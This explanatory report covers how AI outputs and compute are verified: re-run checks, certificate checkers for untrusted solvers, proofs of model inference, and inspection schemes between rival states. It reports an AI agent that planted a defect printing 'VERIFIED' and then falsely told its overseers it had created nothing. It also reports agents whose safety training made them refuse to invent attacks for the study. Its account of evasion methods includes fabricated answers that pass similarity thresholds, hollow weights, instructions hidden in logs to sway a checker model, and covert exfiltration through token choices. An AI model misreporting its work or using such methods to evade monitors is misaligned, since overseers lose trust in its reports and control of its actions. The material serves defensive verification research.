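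The method looks excellent by that test, but it did much worse against recorders that tried to deceive it in four different ways. The table shows how many fabrications the challenger caught.

| What the dishonest recorder submits | Fixed threshold, 1 re-run | Fixed threshold, 5 re-runs | Threshold set for each case, 5 re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer copied from an unrelated question | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
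| A confident but false answer to the right question | 3 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| Whichever of three false answers is closest to a genuine run | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Whichever of four false answers best fits the case-by-case rule | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

One false answer reversed the order of two American Civil War battles and got their dates wrong, yet its distance from the correct answer was only 0.115. The measure mostly reflects a text's topic, and both answers covered the same battles.

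Going from one re-run to five didn't help the fixed threshold. More runs give a more precise estimate of the distance, but the typical false answer to the right question was at a distance of 0.24, well within the limit of 0.608. Honest answers were typically only 0.088 apart. The limit has to be loose enough for the most variable question, which makes it far too loose for most of the others.

The case-by-case rule instead derives the threshold from the re-runs. The challenger measures the distance between every pair of new answers. It accepts the recorded answer if that answer's median distance from the new ones is no more than the average pairwise distance plus one standard deviation. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, the recorded answer has to match closely too. An attacker who knows this rule can still only estimate the threshold, because it has to submit an answer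 before the challenger's re-runs exist.

Part of the improvement comes from stricter checking. The best fixed threshold that rejected no honest answer, 0.437, caught 9 of the 29 confident falsehoods. Alimoğlu could identify that threshold only by looking at the attack results, and the case-by-case rule still caught twice as many. But with only three re-runs, the rule rejected 3 of 15 honest answers, because three distances give a poor estimate of the normal spread. The rule therefore needs more re-runs, mainly to protect honest operators.

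These are small samples from one artificial workflow, and Alimoğlu applied the new rule to stored results rather than in a live system. Even with all 15 honest answers accepted, the true acceptance rate for honest answers could be as low as 80 percent. An attacker who could skip the cases it expected to lose would do better, since the rule caught only 6 of the remaining 10. The false account of the two battles got past both rules.

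These error rates also affect random sampling. If a re-check catches only 66 percent of false reports, 3,000 clean checks rule out a rate of false reports above 0.15 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for a perfect re-check. False rejections are a bigger problem. The fixed threshold wrongly rejects one in 45 honest reports, so 3,000 checks of an honest operator would produce about 67 false accusations, and a clean sample would almost never occur.

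A designer can reduce the difficulty by comparing less text. Two reports that differ only in the word "compliant" or "violation" might be very close on a measure like Alimoğlu's, so a re-check should compare the verdict exactly and allow a tolerance only for the explanation. The original check and the re-check must also use the same settings. In an early version of the experiment, the software took its settings from the computer it ran on, and two honest answers to the same question were 0.95 apart.

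### A small checker for an untrusted solver

For some verdicts, the program that produces the answer can also produce a proof of it, so checking the answer requires neither a tolerance nor a second run. Suppose a verifier has to decide whether any combination of an agent's permissions would let it reach the patient database. A solver, a program that searches for a solution to a set of logical conditions, can look for such a path. If it finds one, anyone can follow the path to confirm that it works. If it reports that none exists, there is nothing to check without a proof, and a false report would hide a real danger.

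The solver can support a negative answer with a certificate, a list of small steps that lead to a contradiction. Take four conditions on two statements, x and y:

1. x or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

No choice of x and y satisfies all four conditions. The certificate's first step uses conditions 1 and 2 to show that x must be true. If x were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would make it false. The second step uses conditions 3 and 4. With x true, condition 3 makes y true and condition 4 makes it false, so there is no solution.

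Finding these steps may take a long search in a problem with millions of conditions, but following them takes no search because the certificate lists the conditions to use at each step. The checker can therefore be a small program, simple enough to prove mathematically that it never accepts a false certificate. The relying party no longer has to trust the solver, because the checker will reject the certificate for any wrong answer, whether the cause was a mistake or an attacker's changes to the solver.

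In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build checkers of this kind. A human reviewed the specifications of what each checker must guarantee, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. For most certificate formats, the agents wrote two checkers with different tools, so that a false certificate would have to pass both. Checking all 3,726 solver answers that a program verifier needed took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as the verifier's own run.

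Philipp then planted defects to find out which ones would get through.

| What the planted defect attacked | Planted | Got through at first | Got through after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker, with proofs of false claims | 5 | 0 | No repair needed |
| The translation of a program into solver questions | 39 | 0 | No repair needed |
| The protected specifications | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The ban on skipping parts of a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
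| The test suite, with tests that test nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| The code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The checkers and the translation check stopped all 44 defects aimed at them, but 14 of the 17 aimed at the surrounding safeguards got through. One safeguard stopped agents from changing a specification with an editing tool but not with an ordinary system command.

The attack on the printed verdict matters most to a relying party. The mathematical proof covered the checker's decision but not the few lines of code that display it. An altered version of the checker rejected a false certificate internally but printed "VERIFIED" whenever a certain setting was on. An AI agent playing the attacker wrote that change, then stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

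Philipp describes several limits. The planted defects were attacks somebody had already thought of, and the repairs were tested against the same attacks. An earlier plan to let AI agents invent their own attacks failed because the agents' safety training made them refuse or stop. The safeguards also run under the same user account as the agents they restrict, so an agent that tried to switch them off might succeed. Nearly all the agents used the same model, so the agents that wrote a specification and those that reviewed it could make the same mistake.

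The checkers are proven to accept only valid certificates, but not to accept every valid one. A checker with a hidden trigger could therefore refuse valid certificates from a chosen subject and still meet its specification, so the relying party should treat a refusal like a missed deadline and record it as "unverified".

A checker that has not itself been proven correct may be no safer than the solver it checks. Philipp found that lrat-check, a widely used checker, accepts a certificate whose last step cites no conditions. It wrongly confirmed that the conditions "x or y is true" and "x is false or y is true" have no solution, although both hold whenever y is true. Someone had already reported the defect and proposed a fix before Philipp's tests.

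A sound checker can still approve a proof of the wrong problem. Sundance, a new solver, ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions. It reported a contradiction that depended on a withdrawn condition and produced a valid proof of that contradiction, and Philipp's own checker accepted the proof. To prevent this, the checker has to read the original problem instead of relying on the solver's version.

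### Proving what a language model did

Anyone who checks a solver's certificate can see the solver's reasoning, which is a problem if the reasoning contains patient records or a company's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual arrangement for AI, a company publishes a commitment to its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. This commitment fixes the weights without disclosing them. The company can then prove, for each answer, that a model with those weights produced it from the given input. A hospital that isn't allowed to see the approved checker model could use such a proof to confirm that the model returned "compliant".

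Proofs of this size have only recently become practical. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves every step of a model with 32 billion parameters, from the prompt to the last word. For 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), producing the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs 6.4 cents. Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

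Because a proof needs exact arithmetic, Sable replaces the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The same input then always gives the same output, so there is no tolerance for an attacker to exploit. But the two versions differ noticeably. Their most likely next token is the same at 86 percent of positions, and the whole-number version scores 81.8 percent on a standard knowledge test, compared with 83.2 percent for the original. The operator also has to run the whole-number version for its customers, because the proof covers only that version.

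Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. The system therefore suits public models, or an auditor who is allowed to see the weights anyway. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters. By default it proves only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. It also can't detect that an operator has cut a reply short. If a checker's report lists its findings one after another, the missing part could contain the violation.

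*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs for models as companies already run them, with a separate limit on the rounding error in each operation. That would remove the need for a whole-number version of the model. It would also bring back a tolerance for error, though a far narrower one than is needed to compare finished texts. An attacker might look for ways to add up many small permitted errors.

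A faster approach applies random sampling to the calculation itself. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system in which the operator commits to every intermediate value and then reveals a few that the verifier picks at random. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 6 milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds for its proof. The verifier leaves most of the calculation unchecked, so a small change is more likely to go undetected.

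All these proofs concern the calculation, not the quality of the judgement. If instructions hidden in a log cause the checker model to answer "compliant", the operator can still produce a valid proof that the model gave that answer. A proof also doesn't establish that the model is as large as advertised. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a company can commit to weights that make most of a large model do nothing. A relying party still needs planted cases to test whether the approved model judges well.

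Sampling makes the cost manageable. At Solberg's prices, proving 3,000 randomly chosen verdicts of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $190 and take one graphics processor a little over three days. If every proof passed, the relying party could conclude that the approved model produced at least 99.9 percent of the verdicts, and honest variation would cause no false alarms. It could also demand a proof for every verdict on a restricted database, at 6 cents each, so that catching a single false verdict would not depend on whether it was sampled.

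## Verifying when each side distrusts the other's equipment

All the checks so far run on a machine that somebody trusts, but two rival states may not have a machine they both trust. Suppose they agree that their large data centres will run only approved AI models and that neither will use those models for covert propaganda. Each state is then the subject in its own data centres and the verifier in the other's. For any one data centre, we call the subject the host and the verifier the inspector.

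The inspector wants a device in the building that records what the computers do. The host fears the device would send its models' weights to a foreign intelligence agency, or report violations that never happened. If the host supplies the device instead, the inspector fears it will omit violations. Cankaya's June 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes the worst case, in which each government colludes with all its domestic companies. Neither side can then count on a chip maker to refuse an order from its own government.

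### Why one shared device is hard to build

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. To confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, they can measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal how the weapon works. Engineers therefore built information barriers, closed systems that analyse the measurement and show the inspector only a yes or no. Cankaya describes two of these systems, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. TRIS used custom hardware to perform one logical operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

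The answer is reliable only if neither side has altered the box. The host could rig it to approve an empty container, or the inspector could rig it to store the secret measurement. According to Cankaya, researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips.

Inspections worked better for missiles than they do for chips, because a missile is hard to disguise, while a chip that leaks secrets looks the same as one that doesn't. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's draft, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

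*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from Oxford, explains why inspecting a chip isn't enough to rule out tampering. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Every known way to image all of them destroys the chip, and nobody can prove that the destroyed chip was identical to the one still in use. Testing a random sample helps if cheating requires altering many chips, but not if one altered chip is enough.

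Experts disagree about how much even a destructive inspection would find. Researchers have hidden malicious functions in a chip by changing its dopants, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. This adds no parts and leaves the layout unchanged, and Cankaya considers it nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more hopeful, citing research that suggests inspectors who strip and scan selected parts of a chip may find even analogue alterations.

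### Cankaya's draft, step by step

Cankaya proposes that each side trust only chips it has made and assembled at home, instead of continuing to look for a shared chip. The two sides would jointly inspect only parts that contain no logic, such as glass fibres and enclosures.

The first four steps run all the time:

1. A user's request enters a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips through an optical fibre, and the answer leaves the same way. The host may use no other route.
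2. A network tap, which is a device that copies passing traffic, divides the traffic into slices and hashes each one. Nobody can reprogram the tap, and it can't tell whether a slice holds a chat reply or part of a file.
3. The tap sends the inspector the hashes and nothing else. The host receives an identical copy. Each side records the arrival time itself, because a tap that supplied the times could hide messages in their last digits.
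4. The host recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, and stores that traffic. It also writes a manifest that lists what the slices contain, such as one answer to one request.

The inspector can start the remaining steps at any later time:

5. The inspector picks some hashes at random and sends the list into a sealed room inside the data centre.
6. The host supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the model, and the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
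7. The room contains at least three small computer clusters. The host trusts one, the inspector another and a third party the last. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the model again, and compares the result with the recorded answer. It then checks whether the model and its use were allowed.
8. If the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides receive it. When nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes that the inspector picked.

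Suppose the host uses an approved model to write propaganda. The tap hashes those requests and answers along with everything else. If the inspector's sample includes them, the host can hand over the real traffic, which contains the propaganda, or harmless traffic, which won't match the hashes. The host also fails the check if it hands over nothing.

A mismatch in step 7 is harder to interpret, because the host may have lied about the work or the settings, or the equipment may be faulty. The design therefore needs the repeated calculation to match the original exactly, without the tolerance that let false answers through in Alimoğlu's tests. Cankaya would have the host record everything that affects rounding, including the chip model, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they handled together. Of these factors, only the number of requests handled together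 changes while a model is in use. With this record, another machine can reproduce the rounding even if it has different chips.

### What each part prevents

A passive splitter is a piece of glass that divides the light from one fibre between two. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres together, and an inspector can examine the join under a microscope. A splitter on the tap's outgoing line gives the host the same signal that the inspector receives. Without it, a rigged tap could send a hash that matched no real traffic, and the host would later fail a check on data that never existed. With the splitter, the host can detect a false hash immediately, and can also detect stolen data sent along with the hashes.

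Correct bits can still carry a hidden signal, for example in their timing or in tiny changes to the light. The host therefore runs a gateway that converts the light to an electrical signal and sends it on as new light, in batches or at random times. The gateway also lets the host mask a violation by changing or dropping a hash, so a second splitter after it returns a copy to the inspector's equipment for comparison. Cankaya hasn't settled how that equipment would raise an alarm, since the host controls the building and the outgoing line. Signing the hashes would at least let the inspector detect a changed hash back home.

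A one-way link has a laser but no light sensor at one end, and a sensor but no laser at the other. On the line that carries the inspector's choices into the sealed room, it stops the inspector's computers from sending secrets back out. This prevents a leak, not a false verdict. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design in which one-way parts also help prevent masking. They let the host watch the inspector's line without being able to send light into it and disturb the hashes.

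Each message also carries numbers that must be unpredictable for security, and a host that chose them freely could use them to smuggle out the results of a forbidden job. To prevent this, the same design uses a device called an active warden to overwrite them with numbers that neither side controls. To produce those numbers, each side secretly chooses a list of bits, commits to it, and then reveals it. The result is 1 wherever the two lists differ and 0 elsewhere. It is random if at least one side chose at random, and the commitment stops either side from changing its list after seeing the other's.

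The last safeguard is a small, simple computer that each side pairs with its fast AI chips in the sealed room, because those chips are too complex for anyone to trust fully. The computer gives the chips the inputs but never the host's claimed answer, and it compares their answer with the claimed one itself. If the host had compromised the inspector's chips and they had the claimed answer, they could repeat it to hide a false record. Without it, they have to do the calculation to get a match. They could still return a deliberately wrong answer to fabricate a violation, but that answer would not match those from the other clusters.

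Cankaya requires all the clusters to agree before a verdict leaves the room, which is stricter than the two-out-of-three majority that withstands one corrupted verifier. This prevents the host's cluster from passing off a violation as compliance and the inspector's from reporting compliance as a violation. But either cluster can block the verdict by disagreeing, which triggers an investigation. A deliberate fault can also leak one bit to the inspector, so the two sides need to agree on how many faults they will accept.

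### Other ways to share the checking

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two sides build, maintain and guard together. Computers in each state's own data centres would produce commitments to their work, using either the security features of existing AI chips or new network devices. The neutral centre would then check the underlying data without showing it to either side. But the centre would need fast chips, and Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully inspect such chips without destroying them. They rely on joint inspection and constant monitoring, and say that a practical plan for the centre still needs to be developed.

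Putting Cankaya's three clusters in the neutral centre could combine the two ideas. Cankaya's tentative plan puts a sealed room in every data centre so that secret data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. But every extra room is another place where secrets could leak, and Cankaya leaves open whether a few shared rooms would be safer.

In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector supplies and secures the computers that do the checking, while the host controls the room around them and limits what leaves it. This protects the host's secrets, but it protects the host less well against a fabricated violation than a design in which the host's own computers repeat the check.

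To avoid relying on this arrangement alone, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if complete, should be able to verify compliance without the others. For example, if the host hides a job from the taps, a power meter may show that the chips used more electricity than the declared work required. The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Meta credited 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, but automation could shrink such teams.

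### When the host's own code is hostile

The inspector has to run the host's code to repeat the host's work, and Baker and colleagues treat that code as a possible attack. For example, a host might submit a training program that copies finished weights hidden in its training data instead of training on the data. Repeating the run would give exactly the declared result, so all the clusters would agree even though the training never took place. Another program might switch to a safer model whenever it received a question about safety.

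One defence would require the host to divide a training program into functions with fixed roles. One measures the model's error, another calculates the correction, and a third applies it. The inspector runs each function in isolation and can replace the one that calculates the correction with its own version, so the host can't easily copy in finished weights. The starting weights and the order of the training data would also have to be random in a way the inspector can check, which defeats tricks that depend on a prepared sequence.

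The inspector only has to notice a hidden trick that affects the sampled work, not prove that the program contains none. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are rules of thumb and that a new attack might get past them.

Hostile code might also exploit a flaw in the inspector's computer and change the verdict. The remedy is to use checking software that is small enough to examine thoroughly. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, while some programs that isolate virtual machines have tens of thousands. In Cankaya's sealed room, the attack would also have to work on all three clusters, or their results would differ. So would any text that the host writes to mislead an AI model that reads the records for signs of forbidden use.

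### Building the checks into AI chips

Security features inside AI chips would give the clearest view of what the chips do, because any outside device has to infer it. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign a certificate of the code and data used in each job. A protected counter would show whether the host had deleted a certificate. Chips could also be designed to stop working without a regularly renewed licence. Unlike Cankaya's taps, this would give the inspector some control over data centres it doesn't know about. But a rival that issues the licences could also shut down the host's computers. Harack and colleagues suggest that the host could issue them itself while the inspector watches.

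The main objection is that the same chip does the work and checks it. The inspector has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and physical attacks on trusted execution environments show that the hardware can fail even when everyone trusts the manufacturer. Most hardware flaws can't be repaired after production, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

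| Proposal | What both sides have to trust | Time needed | Cost | Protection against tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya's draft | Splitters, one-way links, enclosures and guards | Target of weeks or months | Target below 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% | Constant guarding and random inspections |
| Neutral data centre (Harack and colleagues) | The centre, and the devices that produce commitments | Several months for network devices, a few years for the whole system | Major investment, no total given | Joint inspection and constant monitoring |
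| Six layers (Baker and colleagues) | Depends on the layer | Layers that rely on people first, the others after more research | Possibly millions of devices for precise results | Tamper-evident cases, cameras and random inspections |
| New features in AI chips | The chips' designers and manufacturers | Several years | Up to $120 billion for 4 million chips | Built into the chip, and hard to repair |

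Taps at the edge of the data centre are relatively cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that they would initially cost less than 0.01 percent of what the data centre costs, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Sealed rooms, guards and inspections would add to that. Taps on the links between chips are much harder to build, because the traffic on one link can fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less.

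The target of weeks or months is less certain. It depends on most parts already being on sale, but even a simple tap needs a complex chip to turn light into bits. Cankaya acknowledges that securing the supply chain for such chips takes years, even if only one state has to trust them. The inspector could combine chips from several suppliers and compare their output, as the draft suggests, but this works only if the same adversary hasn't compromised all of them.

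### Ways around the draft

A host could follow the rules in every monitored data centre and break them in one that the inspector doesn't know about. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of their design. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction, supported by satellite images and whistleblowers. They point out that a rational host will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If taps catch 95 percent of violations at known sites but the inspector has only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site, such a host would use the hidden site and face about a 30 percent chance of being caught.

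Information can also leave a monitored building without passing through a tap, for example as radio waves, sound or signals on the power lines. Cankaya would use filters, enclosures and jammers to hold these side channels below about a kilobit per second, and considers it unrealistic to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but about ten million characters of text could leak every day, enough for a propaganda campaign. A limit that protects against models being stolen or smuggled out may therefore not enforce a rule about how the host uses them.

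If the repeated calculations match only approximately, a host could smuggle out much more data in the model's ordinary answers than through faked hardware failures, which would carry only about a kilobit per day. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could send out 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact recalculation would close most of this channel.

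The sealed room needs stricter protection than the rest of the building because the inspector can program its computers, which work directly on the host's secrets. A leak of even a few bits could matter. The room may be as small as three server racks, which makes the stricter protection more practical.

Rehearsal weakens the argument that a covert adversary won't risk being caught. Either side can build a copy of the system, practise on it in private, and use an attack only once it works reliably. Cankaya replies that the attack would still have to defeat every layer at once, each time. The inspector can also recheck stored records years later with software that didn't exist during the rehearsal. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the checks for outside review and keeping others secret, so that an attacker can't copy the whole system.

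Three clusters help less if they share a flaw. Cankaya wants them to have different suppliers, hardware and software, but they would all still work from the same specification. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs for one specification often failed on the same inputs. The AI chips are a particular concern, because few companies make them and all three clusters might use the same chip model as the host. A chip with a hidden trigger would then make the same mistake in the data centre and in the sealed room. Keeping the claimed answer secret wouldn't help, because each chip would produce the wrong answer on its own.

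To avoid this, the inspector could convert the host's program to run on different chips or imitate the host's chip in software. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitation is about 10,000 times slower, so it would suit only a very small sample.

Inspectors can be corrupt. One who takes a bribe might ignore a cable that bypasses the tap, and one who works for an intelligence agency might carry secrets out or damage a seal to make the host look guilty. Cankaya suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. Representatives of the host accompany nuclear inspectors at all times. Both sides can also send a suspicious splitter to a laboratory at short notice.

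These precautions matter most during installation, because later comparisons won't reveal a cable that bypassed the tap from the start. But Cankaya leaves secure installation out of the draft and hasn't settled how to power the taps safely.

### What existed by mid-2026

Many of the parts existed when Cankaya published the draft in June 2026, but nobody had combined them into a working system.

| Part | What people had built or tested | What was still missing |
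|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps, including 60 devices at the Frankfurt stock exchange | Taps whose hashes both sides can check |
| Active warden | A version on a programmable network switch | A version with its logic fixed in hardware |
| Tap and warden together | A software simulation at 39 megabits per second | Hardware for a typical link, about 2,500 times faster |
| Exact recalculation | Software that reproduces the rounding of a model with 4 billion parameters | Faster software |
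| Simple computer that checks a complex one | A hardware prototype called TrustGuard | A version for several parties that distrust one another |
| Sealed room | Nuclear information barriers | A first prototype for AI |
| Jammers against side channels | A design | A demonstration in hardware |

Features inside AI chips were further along in practice. The UK AI Security Institute had already piloted some of them in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The partners wanted the pilot to work, so it doesn't show how the features would hold up against a hostile state.

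The system in the draft also suits models in use better than models in training. Training often has no short request and answer to check, and the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data inside the building. In replies to readers of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the online version of the draft, Cankaya suggests checking models in use first, and testing finished models until checks on training are ready.

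Cankaya and colleagues describe a small first demonstration that would use one AI server, one tap with a warden, and one server for the checks. They expect it to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

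## Handling an alarm that may itself be false

If a verifier repeats one of the medical agent's calculations and gets a different answer from the one on record, the operator may have falsified the record. But a memory chip may have flipped a bit, a software update may have changed how the machine rounds numbers, or someone may have corrupted the verifier. The alarm looks the same in every case, and working out its cause is called attribution.

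A relying party that treats every mismatch as a violation will soon punish compliant operators, but dismissing mismatches as glitches encourages cheaters to disguise violations as glitches. The parties therefore need to test the system before it goes live to learn which false alarms it produces and why.

An operator can hide some violations among false alarms even when the false alarm rate is known. Suppose a system normally raises 10 independent false alarms a day, and an operator's violations add one more a day. Over 90 days, the relying party expects 900 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 30, and receives 990. It takes those 90 days for the excess to reach three standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

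### How often an alarm is real

Suppose a system runs one million checks a day. Technical faults cause one false alarm per 100,000 checks, or 10 a day, and real violations cause one alarm every 100 days. Each repeat of the check clears 99 percent of the remaining false alarms and keeps all the real ones. The table shows how many alarms from 1,000 days remain after each repeat.

| Stage | False alarms left | Real alarms left | Chance that an alarm is real |
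|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| After one repeat | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| After two repeats | 1 | 10 | 91% |

The first check is very accurate, but almost all its alarms are false because violations are even rarer than faults.

The improvement depends on the repeats having independent errors. Suppose the 100 false alarms that survive the first repeat all come from a bug in the checking software. A second repeat with the same software confirms all 100, so the chance that an alarm is real stays at 9 percent. An investigator who assumed independence would put it at 91 percent, but ten of every eleven accusations would be wrong.

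An attacker who controls the equipment used to repeat a check can confirm a fabricated violation or clear a real one. Repeating the check can't correct falsified evidence, so the investigator also needs a second record of the event.

Several alarms may have one cause. When Laws and colleagues tested their monitor for SAGA's Provider, a single attack sometimes set off more than one alarm, because the monitor also flagged mismatches that resulted from the first one. Investigators should group alarms that share a cause before treating the number of alarms as evidence.

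### From an alarm to a decision

The parties should agree on a procedure before the first alarm, while none of them knows whom it will accuse.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the record, the verdict, the software, its settings and the state of the machines. Put hashes of the copies in a witnessed log.
2. **Repeat the check on independent equipment.** Use different hardware and software under a different operator, and compare the record with a second one if it exists.
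3. **Disclose more by agreed steps.** The subject first reveals the disputed entry, then the entries around it, and finally gives a neutral expert the full record. Each step has a deadline and follows only if the previous one left the question open.
4. **Decide whether the subject or the verifier is at fault.** "Technical fault" and "unresolved" must also be possible findings.
5. **Restore or penalise.** Lift the restrictions on a subject that complied, and tell everyone who received the alarm. Repair faulty equipment, and penalise whoever cheated, including a verifier.

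An agreed limit on unresolved alarms stops a subject from explaining away each one as bad luck. Exceeding it could trigger a physical inspection.

Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the damage. In the design by Laws and colleagues, one confirmed detection is enough to trigger a rebuild of a component from a trusted image, and users can pause their agents meanwhile. The rebuild erases traces of the attack unless someone copies the disks first.

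Extra monitoring can help identify which component failed. Laws and colleagues suggest recording the traffic between the Provider's controller and its database. If a revocation has no effect, this record shows whether the controller failed to pass it on or the database failed to store it.

### Verdicts that a third party can check

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) described how computers run by different organisations can prove one another's faults. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. It attaches a signed hash of its log to every message, and the receiver replies with a signed hash of its own log. Neither can later deny the exchange or invent a message the other never signed.

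Other computers act as auditors. They collect the signed hashes, request the matching log, and replay its inputs through a trusted copy of the software. If the outputs differ from the logged ones, the log and the signed hash together prove the fault. Anyone can repeat this check, so nobody has to trust the accuser.

An AI verifier can make its verdicts accountable in the same way. It signs a single statement containing its verdict, the hashes of the evidence and the rules, and the program version and settings. The collector has already signed the evidence, so the verifier can't make it up. Suppose the verifier accuses the medical agent of opening the patient database. A third party obtains the evidence, confirms that it matches the signed hash, and runs the approved program on it. If the result is "compliant", the signed statement proves that the verifier issued a false verdict.

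| What the third party finds | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| The approved program gives a different verdict on the same evidence | The verifier |
| One verifier signed conflicting verdicts on the same evidence and rules | The verifier |
| The verdict follows from the evidence, but an independent record contradicts it | One of the two recorders |
| The verdict follows from the evidence, and an independent record agrees | The subject |
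| Nobody can produce evidence that matches the hash | Whoever had the duty to keep it |

The proof shows which key signed the false verdict, but not why the verdict was false. A bug or an intruder with a stolen key could produce the same proof as a deliberate lie by the machine's owner, so the investigator still has to examine the machine before penalising the owner.

A computer that fails to respond calls for a milder response than one proven to have misbehaved. In PeerReview, a computer that doesn't answer a challenge is only "suspected", because its network may be slow, and it can clear itself by answering. Other computers treat it as "exposed" only when they have proof of misbehavior. Until it answers, they can refuse to deal with it, which gives it a reason to answer. In a test on a video-streaming network, a participant that forwarded content only when challenged had to send more data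 than one that cooperated.

Replay works only if the same inputs always produce the same output. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore record the starting value of any random number generator and the time of each event. A checker that uses a language model would also have to record everything that affects rounding. Otherwise, a different answer on replay would be weak evidence of a fault. The method also needs at least one honest auditor for each dishonest computer, and it can't detect false information from outside, such as their example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale.

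Accountability also increases network traffic. In an email system with five auditors per computer, it raised average traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second, though the auditors could do much of their work at quiet times.

### What the accused may see and challenge

To find a mistake in an accusation, the accused operator needs the signed verdict, the exact rule it allegedly broke, the evidence and the results of any repeat runs. It should be able to supply missing evidence, such as a permission that someone deleted from the log, and to ask for another run on equipment it trusts. Deadlines keep a guilty operator from using these rights to delay the decision indefinitely.

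Planted cases and the choice of the next sample have to stay secret. If an accusation depends on a planted case, the relying party can either show the case to a neutral expert or reveal it and stop using it.

The accused can usually answer a charge without seeing other people's records. Haeberlen and colleagues let an auditor prove a fault in a file server using only the relevant parts of the disk. In a dispute between states, a public verdict could contain just the hashes of the disputed data. The accused state could use them to look up the data, while outsiders would learn nothing about its contents.

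Before publishing, investigators can also let the accused comment on the findings. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the findings of the official investigation into a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates. The investigators gave former employees a draft to check and used their relevant comments. They gave details about the intruder's identity to the authorities and left them out of the public version.

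### DigiNotar in 2011

A certificate authority such as DigiNotar is a verifier, and the people whose browsers accept its certificates are the relying parties.

The intruder entered DigiNotar's outer web servers on June 17, 2011, reached the network that held its certificate servers on July 1, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar discovered the problem on July 19, when a broken routine test started working again and found certificates that were not in the office records. Staff revoked the false certificates they could identify and hired a security firm. By the end of July they believed they had contained the break-in.

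They had missed a certificate that covered Google's sites. Attackers used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. On August 28 a Gmail user posted a warning displayed by the Chrome browser, which made an extra check on Google's certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately reporting the attack to its customers or the authorities.

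DigiNotar's own status service had helped the attackers. Browsers sent it a certificate's serial number to check whether the certificate was still valid. The service generally returned "good" for numbers missing from the company's records, which the standard allowed, and it did so 654,313 times for the false Google certificate. From September 1, it returned "revoked" for any such number.

Even that change left a gap, because the service checked only a certificate's serial number. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the certificate software might let an intruder give a false certificate the serial number of a genuine one, and the service would then have approved it.

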